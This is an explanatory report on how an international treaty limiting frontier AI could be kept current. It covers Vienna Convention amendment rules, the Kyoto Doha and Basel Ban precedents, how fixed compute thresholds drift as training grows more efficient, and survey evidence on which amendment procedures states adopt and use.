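# Amendment procedures and technical annexes for keeping an AI treaty current

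## What would have to be kept current, and what does ordinary treaty law allow?

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it, which are called parties once it is in force for them. Changing a treaty normally requires the same kind of consent as making it. Governments negotiate a new text, and each then seeks approval at home, which can take years. That delay does little harm to a treaty on diplomatic immunity. But a treaty limiting artificial intelligence (AI) would contain figures, definitions and test methods tied to a technology that changes within months, so the procedure for changing it would matter about as much as its original limits. No treaty limiting frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is in force, so most of the evidence on what works comes from shipping, health, chemicals and arms control, where diplomats have faced versions of this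 problem.

### AI treaties in December 2026

The closest thing to an AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Signing does not make a state a party. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists one, deposited by the EU on 15 May 2026, so the convention is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members.

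The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would not cap frontier AI. Its full text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), obliges parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence and mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party need only assess for itself whether certain uses call for a ban.

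The newest proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November 2026. It would be agreed during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves science and medicine but is kept from bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. There is no treaty text so far, and it is unclear whether the compact would be legally binding. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks the plan needs support from the United States and China.

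### The layers of a treaty

Different parts of a treaty go out of date at different speeds. Its purpose, such as keeping advanced AI under human control, could stand for decades. Core duties come next, such as reporting large training runs, admitting inspectors and not training beyond a limit. Parties would reopen these only if they learned that a duty was aimed at the wrong thing. Definitions are less stable. A definition of "training run" written for one way of building models stops fitting when developers adopt another. Numerical limits also need updating. For example, a compute threshold caps the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold becomes less strict. Test and verification methods probably need the most frequent attention, since a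 test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may be of little use to inspectors next year.

This ordering is a judgment, and careless drafting can change it. For example, a definition that names a particular technique may become outdated before a number does.

One way to handle the problem is to leave out the fast-changing layers, as the Council of Europe convention does. It sets out a purpose (article 1) and duties, and its definition of an AI system (article 2) is broad enough to survive a good deal of technical change. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Article 16 requires parties to provide for testing before first use "where appropriate", but prescribes no test. The convention contains no numerical limits or technical annexes, though its preamble allows for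 "further instruments" on specific issues.

A treaty that restricted frontier training could not work this way, because an inspector needs a number, or something just as checkable, to decide whether a data centre is in breach. The common solution is to put such material in an annex, which is still an integral part of the treaty but often has an easier amendment procedure. How quickly an annex can be changed depends on its amendment clause, as the Kyoto Protocol will show.

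### Three steps, and the default at each

A change to a treaty goes through three steps. Adoption fixes the wording but does not by itself bind anyone. Entry into force makes the new wording law. Coverage determines which parties it binds. Drafters can set the rules for each step separately, and at each they choose between protecting a state's veto and getting the change through quickly.

Where a treaty does not set its own amendment rules, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) supplies default ones. The International Trade Centre's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes the convention, nicknamed the "treaty on treaties", as a codification of customary law that already bound states.

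| Step | Setting that protects a veto | Setting that favours speed | Vienna Convention default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Every party must agree to the text | A majority vote is enough | All states drawing up the text must consent; at an international conference, two thirds of those voting |
| Entry into force | Every party must ratify | A modest number of ratifications is enough, or the change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object | All states that negotiated the change must consent |
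| Coverage | The change binds only states that accept it | The change binds every party, including those that voted against it | The change binds only states that accept it |

A state that can block an amendment's adoption or entry into force stops the change for everybody, while a state that can only refuse to be bound can keep itself out but cannot stop the others. Governments can accept losing the veto over adoption because a vote on wording does not bind them, and many treaties combine a majority vote on adoption with a strict requirement that each state consent before it is bound.

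### What articles 39 to 41 allow

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention states the general principle that parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 sets out the procedure for treaties with many parties and begins "Unless the treaty otherwise provides". Every faster procedure in this field depends on that phrase. States can agree in advance to almost any method of amendment, including one that binds them without a new signature, as long as they write it into the treaty they first ratify.

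If the drafters include no amendment procedure, whoever proposes an amendment must notify all the contracting states, and each of them may take part in deciding what to do about it and in negotiating the result. Any state entitled to join the original treaty may also join the amended one. The amendment does not bind an existing party that declines it. The old version still governs between that party and the states that accepted the amendment.

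Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and an amendment lowers the cap to 10^25. States A and B accept the amendment, but C does not. A and B are then bound to each other by the lower cap, but each is still bound to C by the higher one. If D joins later and does not declare otherwise, article 40 makes it a party to the amended treaty in its dealings with A and B, and to the unamended treaty in its dealings with C. Two versions of the treaty are then in force, and which one applies depends on which two states are involved.

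The default rule works tolerably well for some subjects. A shipment of waste has an exporting state and an importing state, so the version of the treaty that binds both of them applies. A training run doesn't involve a second state in this way. A cannot limit the same run to 10^25 towards B and 10^26 towards C, so in practice it obeys the lower cap everywhere. C may still train up to the old limit, and A has no legal ground for complaint. Because the rule restrains the states that accept a tighter limit and leaves their competitors under the old one, each state has a fairly strong reason to wait for others to accept first.

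Article 41 lets some of the parties change the treaty among themselves if the treaty permits it. If the treaty neither permits nor prohibits the change, the change must not affect the other parties' rights and obligations, or depart from a provision in a way that is incompatible with carrying out the treaty's purpose as a whole. The group must also notify the other parties. On a natural reading, a few AI powers could use article 41 to hold one another to a stricter cap, but two of them could not use it to excuse each other from the cap altogether.

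Two other articles bear on the time problem. Under article 25, states may agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, and unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can end this for itself by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party. Article 62 lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. It would be of little use here. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and the drafters of an AI treaty could hardly claim that progress in AI took them by surprise. In any case it offers a way out of an old limit and no way to a new one. (Parties can also come to agree on a new reading of old words, which is a separate route from amendment.)

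### The Doha Amendment, 2012 to 2020

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for developed countries. A second round of targets was due to start on 1 January 2013, and the parties adopted the amendment containing it in Doha on 8 December 2012. The targets were in an annex, but the protocol applied the same acceptance rule to that annex as to its main text. The amendment would enter into force ninety days after three quarters of the parties had accepted it, and only for those that had accepted it. The UNFCCC, the UN's climate change secretariat, calculated that this required 144 acceptances.

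Collecting the ratifications took almost eight years. Jamaica ratified on 1 October 2020 and Nigeria, the 144th, the next day, hours before the deadline, as Climate Home News reported in *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). The United Nations' notice, *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020), therefore gave 31 December 2020 as the date of entry into force. Under the Doha decision, which the UNFCCC published, the second round of targets ended that same day, so the amendment took effect on the last day of the period it governed.

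The delay did less harm than the dates suggest. The Doha decision allowed parties to apply the amendment provisionally in the meantime. The 37 countries with targets had to cut their emissions by at least 18% from 1990 levels by 2020, and by 2018 they had cut them by 25.3%. Climate Home News called the entry into force "mostly symbolic". But these countries were willing to meet modest targets without being legally bound. Japan, Russia and Canada refused to take part in the second round, and nothing in the procedure could make them. A limit that states would keep only if it were law would have gone unenforced for the whole eight years.

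The delay was mostly due to developing countries that had no targets to meet and had still not ratified. They did not object to the amendment, but they had no particular reason to spend parliamentary time on it, and the three-quarters threshold was based on all parties, including them. An AI treaty with wide membership would have the same problem, since only a handful of states host frontier training.

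### The Basel Ban Amendment, 1995 to 2019

The Basel Convention regulates trade in hazardous waste. On 22 September 1995 its parties adopted an amendment that prohibits EU states, members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and Liechtenstein from exporting such waste to all other countries. According to the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty*, the amendment added a paragraph to the preamble, a provision on states' duties and a new annex. It entered into force on 5 December 2019, more than 24 years after its adoption.

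Part of that delay came from a badly drafted clause. Down To Earth's *Basel Ban Amendment becomes law* attributes the delay to uncertainty over how to interpret the convention, and *Ban Amendment*, by the Basel Action Network, which campaigned for the ban, explains the uncertainty. The convention required acceptance by three quarters of the parties, which some took to mean the parties present and voting in 1995 and others took to mean all current parties, a total that rose every time another state joined. Indonesia and Switzerland brokered a settlement in favour of the first reading, which required 66 ratifications from the 1995 group. Croatia supplied the last of them on 6 September 2019.

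The ban became law because of the choice of denominator. The convention had 187 parties by then, so the rival reading would have required about 140 ratifications. Agence Europe, in *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019), put the number at 97, and the United Nations treaty register has since listed 104, which would still be too few under the rival reading.

Where the ban is law, it has large gaps. Agence Europe listed the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea among the countries that had not ratified. All six belong to the OECD, so they are among the exporters the ban was meant to cover.

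Doha and the Basel Ban are notorious because they were slow, so they should not be taken as typical of explicit acceptance, the rule that a change binds only after states formally ratify it. Better drafting would also have helped in both cases. Basel needed a clear denominator, and Kyoto needed a threshold that counted only states with targets. The Council of Europe's AI convention, however, has a stricter rule than either. Under article 28, the organisation's Committee of Ministers approves an amendment, which then enters into force thirty days after all parties have accepted it. This avoids the two-version problem, because an amendment binds all parties or none, but it also lets any one party hold up a new definition of "artificial intelligence system" indefinitely by not acting on it. Under that rule, the Basel Ban would not be in force today, and the Doha Amendment, which had 148 acceptances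 by June 2022, would have expired without becoming law.

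## How fast would the technical terms of an AI treaty go out of date?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has drafted an agreement with numerical limits of the kind the Council of Europe left out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Developers could put no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into a model that existed before the agreement. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The drafters describe many of these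 numbers as guesses.

The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP), DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24) are just above that limit. The drafters estimated that 50 to 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably passed 10^26, a hundred times the proposed limit.

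### Why a fixed limit becomes less strict

Suppose better algorithms and training data cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor g each year. A model trained at a threshold T, t years after a treaty is signed, then performs like a model trained at the time of signing with

T × g^t

Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year, an estimate based on models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model trained at the 10^24 FLOP limit one year after signing would match one trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP at signing. The equivalent would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and 2.7 × 10^25 after three. Within about a year, developers could lawfully train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3, which took more compute to train than the limit MIRI proposed.

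Newer estimates of g run from about half that figure to twenty times it. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a gain of about 1.6× a year if data and model size stay fixed. Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pooled four estimates into about 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×, although half the weight goes to the cost of running models rather than training them. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which gives 16× or 60× depending on how one averages the data.

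For each rate, the table shows how much training compute it would have taken at signing to match a model later trained at the 10^24 limit.

| Yearly gain (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to drift by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Gundlach) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 9.8 years |
| 2.5 (Tadepalli) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5.0 years |
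| 3 (Scher and colleagues) | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 10 (Epoch AI) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 2.0 years |
| 60 (MIRI, high estimate) | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 years |

The table includes the last column because the largest training runs of early 2026 were 100 times above the proposed ban. Once the limit is out of date by that factor, developers can match the capabilities of those runs without breaking it. The monitoring line, at 10^22, is 100 times below the ban, so by the same date, models that nobody has to report would be as capable as models that the agreement originally prohibited.

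### How far to trust the estimates

The estimates differ so much mainly because there is little data. To get its high figures, MIRI took a series of capability levels and, for each, fitted a line through the successive models that had reached it with the least computation. Some of those lines were fitted to only two or three models. One level gave a gain of 2× a year and another gave almost 30,000×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that comparing individual models can be even more misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or roughly 240 million×.

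Even critics of the high figures tend to accept that g is above 3. One of them, in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, called the method unreliable but forecast that the computation needed to reach one particular benchmark score would fall nearly thirteenfold in the year to September 2026. The critic added that this measure overstates real progress, partly because developers train towards the benchmarks. A simpler check implies a lower gain of 2× to 5× a year. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a general-knowledge test.

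A cap might also slow the drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new training methods at different scales. For a small run of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may have cut the computation required by a factor of only about 20, compared with a well-known estimate of 22,000 for the whole field. If the big gains appear only in big runs, some of what looks like steady invention comes from developers training larger models, which a treaty would stop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability stalls once training compute stops growing, but it also suggests that developers with fixed compute might get better at using small runs.

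Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, supports the same conclusion. It makes catching up with an existing model much cheaper but, as Epoch AI notes, does not give access to capabilities beyond those of the larger model. Under a ban on large runs, permitted models might therefore approach the old frontier quickly and slow down once they reached it. The entries for g = 60 after two and three years far exceed any existing training run, and I would not read them as forecasts.

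The draft also prohibits research into more efficient training, which would lower g if states could enforce it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would need some restriction of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. Other developments could raise g, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions the automation of AI research. Progress is also uneven from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. If a treaty lowered its limit by a fixed percentage every year, the limit would be too high after the next such jump.

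### Why the same limit also catches too much

Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to exceed a fixed limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5× a year and the growth in spending on AI hardware at about 2.5×, which together increase total compute about 3.75× a year. At that rate, a developer that trains with 10^23 FLOP today would reach the 10^24 limit in under two years. With a flat budget, it would take under six. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown faster, at about 5× a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that pace, a developer goes from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months.

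Many of the models that exceed the threshold will be harmless. A system that reads medical scans or drives a car might need a lot of computation without approaching superhuman general ability. The draft allows exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but each exemption requires an official decision, and the number of applicants grows every year.

These two kinds of drift call for opposite corrections. With g = 3, parties that wanted to hold capability constant would have to lower the limit from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP over three years. Parties that wanted the limit to keep pace with the growth in computing, so that it caught roughly the same developers as before, would have to raise it to about 5 × 10^25. Revising the number is therefore partly a political decision about which problem is worse, and engineers can't settle it with a formula. (The EU's AI Act also uses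 a compute threshold, which the European Commission has the power to change.)

The limit on chips has the same problem, but worse. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals owned that many. If compute per dollar improves by 1.5× a year, the same computing power will cost about $150,000 in 2028, and more small firms and universities will own enough to need inspection. Meanwhile, Scher and colleagues calculate that, with g = 3, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks by a factor of three each year. After three years, a threshold of 16 H100s would have fallen to less than one. Barnett thinks that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

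### Units of measurement

A treaty that counted chips would go out of date quickly, because each generation is more powerful than the last. Epoch AI reports that the number of TPUs, the AI chips Broadcom makes for Google, that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. Those roughly 800,000 chips were equivalent to 2 million H100s, so six of them would come close to the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

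Measuring in H100-equivalents solves that problem but leaves others. The unit is based on processing speed, but training also depends on memory and the connections between chips. The version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets the cluster limit by speed alone, while the version with commentary adds a memory limit to prevent developers from spreading a large run over many small clusters. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider technical thresholds for chips always imperfect and say that states should monitor and renegotiate them.

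FLOP is also a less stable unit than it looks, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The draft counts the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers can't shrink the total by switching format. But this rule makes the limit stricter as developers move to lower-precision numbers. By the drafters' calculation, 16 H100s working in 8-bit format at half their maximum speed would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. In 16-bit format they would take four years. Newer chips with the same rating that handled 4-bit numbers at twice the 8-bit speed would take one year, although the extra operations might not produce a better model.

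Inspection schedules can also go out of date, even if nobody trains a new model. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two AI powers during which their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the weaker side would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader, but two years later it would need less than six. The figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible, so an interval between inspections that leaves time to respond in the first year may be too long by the third.

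### What counts as training

The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This includes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A definition limited to pre-training (the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) would already be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training. However, the draft's definitions apply to each run separately, with no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could argue that ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP all respect the 10^23 limit on further training.

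Distillation fits the definition badly. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model. The draft's wording seems to have the same effect, since running a large model to produce training material does not change any model's parameters. A developer with a powerful old model could use it to make a strong new one while staying well below the limit.

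The definition does not cover computation at run time. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and more computation at that stage can improve the answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 5× to 10× a year, so a capability that is too expensive to use one year may be affordable the next. Barnett thinks governments may have to monitor how developers run models as well as how they train them, though the heaviest use might require large clusters that are already under inspection.

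### Limits based on capability tests

A limit on what a model can do would avoid much of this. It would not loosen as training became more efficient, it would apply whether a capability came from pre-training, distillation or long reasoning, and it would allow large but harmless models. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer such a limit, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Capabilities can be tested only once a model exists, and that may be too late, because a state has no reliable way to show others that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model, as Barnett points out. The draft therefore uses compute to decide which runs need permission, and lets the treaty's technical body pause an approved run if the model shows worrying capabilities.

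Tests also go out of date. Test questions leak into training data, and developers optimise for well-known benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than real ability. Once most models score near the maximum, a benchmark can no longer distinguish strong models from very strong ones. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to turn a score into a clear red line.

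A passing result on a capability test can also go out of date, because developers keep improving models after pre-training. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study which found that individual improvements of this kind were usually equivalent to increasing training compute by 5× to 30×. A treaty that relied on capability tests would need a way to replace the tests and to retest models that had already passed.

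## Which amendment procedures do states choose, and which do they use?

The best evidence on which amendment procedures states accept, and which they go on to use, comes from environmental law, where scientific knowledge changes quickly, as it does in AI. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, surveyed 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015, each by three or more states.

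Fewer than half of these treaties (335) contain an amendment procedure. States can amend the other 356, but only under the Vienna Convention's default rules. The survey found only one treaty from before 1945 with a procedure, a 1911 convention on fur seals in the North Pacific. By the early 2000s, almost 70% of new environmental treaties had one. But the mix of strict and lenient procedures has hardly changed, so they have not become easier to use.

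### Four families of procedure

Bélanger and Morin recorded each treaty's rules for adoption, entry into force and coverage. Where a treaty lacked one of these rules, they inferred it from the Vienna Convention. If parties had to seek consensus but could vote when that failed, they counted the procedure as majority rule. The 335 treaties contain 491 procedures, because a treaty can have several, such as one for its main text and another for its annexes. Of these procedures, 163 apply only to annexes. The procedures represent 52 of the 124 possible combinations of rules, which the survey groups into four families according to who can block a change and whom it binds.

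Under a Hard Veto procedure, any party can block an amendment for everyone, and an amendment that passes binds everyone. Under the 2013 agreement on Arctic oil spills, for example, all parties must agree to an amendment in writing, and it enters into force 120 days after the last party reports that it has finished its domestic approval. The Council of Europe's AI convention would also belong in this category.

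With a Soft Veto, any party can block an amendment's adoption, but once the amendment is adopted, a party can only decline to be bound by it. For example, the parties to the 2001 treaty on plant genetic resources for food and agriculture must adopt an amendment by consensus. Once two thirds of them have ratified it, it binds only the parties that ratified. A government can therefore avoid the embarrassment of a public veto by agreeing to an amendment it does not intend to ratify.

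Soft Majority procedures remove the veto over adoption but still let each party decline to be bound by an amendment. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, three quarters of the parties voting can adopt an amendment if consensus fails. It enters into force when three quarters of the parties have accepted it, and only for those that have. Some procedures of this type are very slow, including those used for the Doha Amendment and the Basel Ban. Tacit acceptance is also of this type, but it can be much faster because states don't have to ratify anything.

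In the Hard Majority family, a party that loses the vote can neither block the change nor stay in the treaty on the old terms. The 2006 International Tropical Timber Agreement gives members 90 days to ratify an amendment once enough others have done so, and those that miss the deadline cease to be members. Fourteen of the 30 procedures in this family remove such states automatically. The other 16 bind a state that objected unless it withdraws from the treaty, but they mostly concern minor matters. A few cover serious obligations, but Bélanger and Morin found that states had never amended those treaties.

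| Family | Who can block a change | Whom it binds | Procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Any party | Every party | 166 (33.8%) | 8 | 0.87 |
| Soft Veto | Any party, but only at adoption | Parties that accept or do not object | 100 (20.4%) | 13 | 0.62 |
| Soft Majority | Only a large enough group | Parties that accept or do not object | 193 (39.3%) | 38 | 2.75 |
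| Hard Majority | Only a large enough group | Every party that stays in the treaty | 30 (6.1%) | 30 | 1.40 |

Two procedures were too unclear to classify. The two veto families together make up 54% of all procedures, but they appear mostly in small treaties. Unanimity is harder to reach with more parties, so states in large treaties have more reason to give it up.

### How often states amend their treaties

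By 2015, states had amended the treaties with an amendment procedure 1.42 times on average, and those without one 0.10 times. Among treaties amended at least once, the averages were 5.58 and 2.33. Dividing the first pair of averages by the second implies that states had amended only about 25% of the treaties with a procedure and about 4% of those without. Most amendment procedures in environmental law may therefore never have produced an amendment.

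Treaties with Soft Majority procedures average 2.75 amendments, by far the most. But treaties with a Hard Veto average more amendments than those with a Soft Veto (0.87 against 0.62), even though Hard Veto is the stricter of the two, so these averages are not enough to conclude that removing the veto over adoption triples the rate of change. One likely reason for the higher Hard Veto average is the number of parties, since eight governments can often reach unanimity without much trouble. The averages are also per treaty, so where a treaty has one procedure for its text and another for its annexes, they do not show which one states used.

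Another problem is that states which expect to make frequent changes have more reason to write an amendment procedure in the first place. In *Checking for Updates*, Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023) tried to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of that expectation. They followed 371 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015 and estimated how the chance of a change at any given time depended on each treaty's features. After controlling for subject, strictness, the number of signatories and how far the signatories' political preferences diverged, they found that treaties with clauses providing for amendments or additions were amended at about five times the rate of those without. Treaties with a regular conference of the parties were amended at 4.6 times the rate of those without one. Laurens and colleagues accept that other conditions could still explain both the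 clauses and the amendments.

What a treaty regulates may affect how often it is amended. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* found that, in a sample of 647 treaties, those restricting economic activity tended to have more amendments. It argues that such restrictions give interest groups a way to press for further commitments. An AI treaty would restrict a very valuable activity, so governments might face pressure to revise it whatever its amendment clause said, though AI developers would presumably want looser limits.

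Amendment counts are also a poor measure of importance, since an amendment that adds one species to a list counts as much as one that bans an industry's main product. And they miss changes made without an amendment. States have never amended the 1996 Inter-American convention on sea turtles, but Laurens and colleagues point out that its conference of the parties has supplemented it with numerous resolutions. Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, describes a European protocol that required states to cut sulphur emissions by 30% by 1993. The treaty's governing body later interpreted this as a duty to keep emissions down after 1993 too, which contributed to findings that some states were in breach.

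It is also unclear how far the results apply outside environmental law, or to treaties signed since 2015. Fitzmaurice and Merkouris's *Amendment/Modification/Revision of Treaties* (2020) covers multilateral treaties in all fields, 2,919 of them by Bélanger and Morin's count. It found 348 environmental treaties with amendment provisions, close to Bélanger and Morin's number. But it recorded the rules for adoption separately from the rules on who is bound, so its data cannot show how the two work together. Boockmann and Thurner's earlier *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties* examined 102 treaties, but combined amendment and arbitration rules into a single flexibility score. Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) samples treaties from several fields and analyses how long they last and how states can leave them, but according to Bélanger and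 Morin it seldom mentions amendments. For arms control, probably the closest parallel to a limit on frontier AI, the evidence has to come mainly from individual treaties.

### Annexes

States are readier to give up control over annexes than over a treaty's main text. Of the procedures that apply only to annexes, 53% are Soft Majority procedures. The difference is larger for treating silence as consent, which states have accepted in environmental law almost only for annexes. In the survey's full breakdown, a change binds every party that fails to object in time under 69 of the 163 annex procedures, but under only 5 of the other 328.

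This is a reason to put an AI treaty's compute thresholds and test methods in an annex. However, environmental annexes often list species, substances or zones, and Bélanger and Morin suggest that differences between parties cause less trouble in such annexes than in a treaty's core obligations. A cap on training compute would be a core obligation even in an annex. States might therefore require the same strict amendment procedure for the annex as for the main text, as they did for the emission targets in the Kyoto Protocol.

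### Powerful states and the veto

Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely to have Hard Veto procedures and less likely to have Hard Majority ones. China's treaties tend to have Soft Majority procedures, like those of Senegal, Peru and Mexico. Bélanger and Morin attribute China's pattern partly to the kind of treaty it joins. China had signed 90 of the agreements, while the states in the comparison had signed an average of 174. China's agreements also had more parties, an average of 102 against 67 for the others, and large treaties tend to use majority procedures regardless of which states belong to them. China's record is therefore weak evidence that it would let other states outvote it on AI, especially in a small treaty with the United States.

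The survey also measures how unequal the parties are:

asymmetry = (richest party's GDP ÷ all parties' GDP) − (1 ÷ number of parties)

The top quarter of treaties starts at about 0.5 in the Hard Veto family and at 0.3 or lower in each of the others. Bélanger and Morin infer that a dominant state does not want to give up its bargaining power by accepting a procedure that lets others change the treaty without its agreement. The measure fits AI poorly, though, because a treaty between two equally rich states scores zero even if either state could make it worthless by refusing a change.

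*A springboard or a safeguard?* (Laurens 2024) examines 1,137 environmental agreements, about two thirds of them bilateral, for four kinds of tool that help states adapt an agreement: monitoring, outside advice, provisions for amendments or additions, and permanent treaty bodies. The predicted chance that an agreement had all four was 9% among states whose UN votes differed most and 2% among those whose votes were most alike. Power asymmetry between the states had no significant effect. Laurens concludes that states use these tools mainly to protect themselves against partners they are unsure of.

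That is mildly encouraging for a treaty between rivals and is compatible with the survey's finding. Laurens counted tools for changing a treaty without asking who could block their use, so two rivals could include them all in a treaty and still keep a veto over every amendment.

### One opt-out among six parties

The most common family, Soft Majority, lets a treaty split into an old version and a new one. Bélanger and Morin count pairs of states to show how quickly this can happen. Six parties form 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2). If one party stays out of an amendment, the old text still governs its relations with the other five, or a third of the pairs. If two stay out, the old text governs nine pairs, because each of the two forms four pairs with the states that accepted and they form one with each other.

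Suppose that only two of the six parties host frontier training, and that an amendment lowers the compute cap. If one of these two powers stays out, the new text still governs 10 of the 15 pairs, but not the most important one, the pair formed by the two powers. The other power would then probably refuse the amendment too. If two of the minor parties stay out instead, most pairs remain under the old text, but the lower cap binds both powers and the amendment achieves nearly all of its intended effect. In a treaty with 100 parties, one power's refusal would affect only 99 of 4,950 pairs, or 2%.

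For a treaty like this, a power's right to opt out is in practice close to a veto. The high amendment rate of Soft Majority treaties is therefore a poor guide to what the same procedure would achieve. (A side agreement under article 41 of the Vienna Convention would need both powers as well, and Bélanger and Morin, citing the legal scholar Jutta Brunnée, think that states do not seem to use that article in practice.)

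Some treaties in the survey base their rules on what each party has at stake. Amendments to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty can bind parties that never accepted them, but the original parties (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union) each have a veto. The Tropical Timber Agreement gives producers and consumers 1,000 votes per group, divided partly by share of the timber market. An amendment needs acceptance from members with 75% of the votes in each group. An AI treaty could require the consent of the states that host frontier training and let a majority bind everyone else. That would prevent small parties from delaying an amendment, as they did at Doha. But a fixed compute cap becomes less strict every year, so a state with a veto could get looser limits by refusing to accept a lower cap.

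## How does tacit acceptance work, and when does it break down?

Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object in time, so governments cannot delay it by never getting round to ratifying it, as most of those that held up the Doha Amendment did. The best-known example is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, which has used tacit acceptance for about fifty years to update its two main treaties. The Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS) covers matters such as ship construction and fire protection, and MARPOL covers pollution from ships.

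### Why shipping stopped waiting for ratifications

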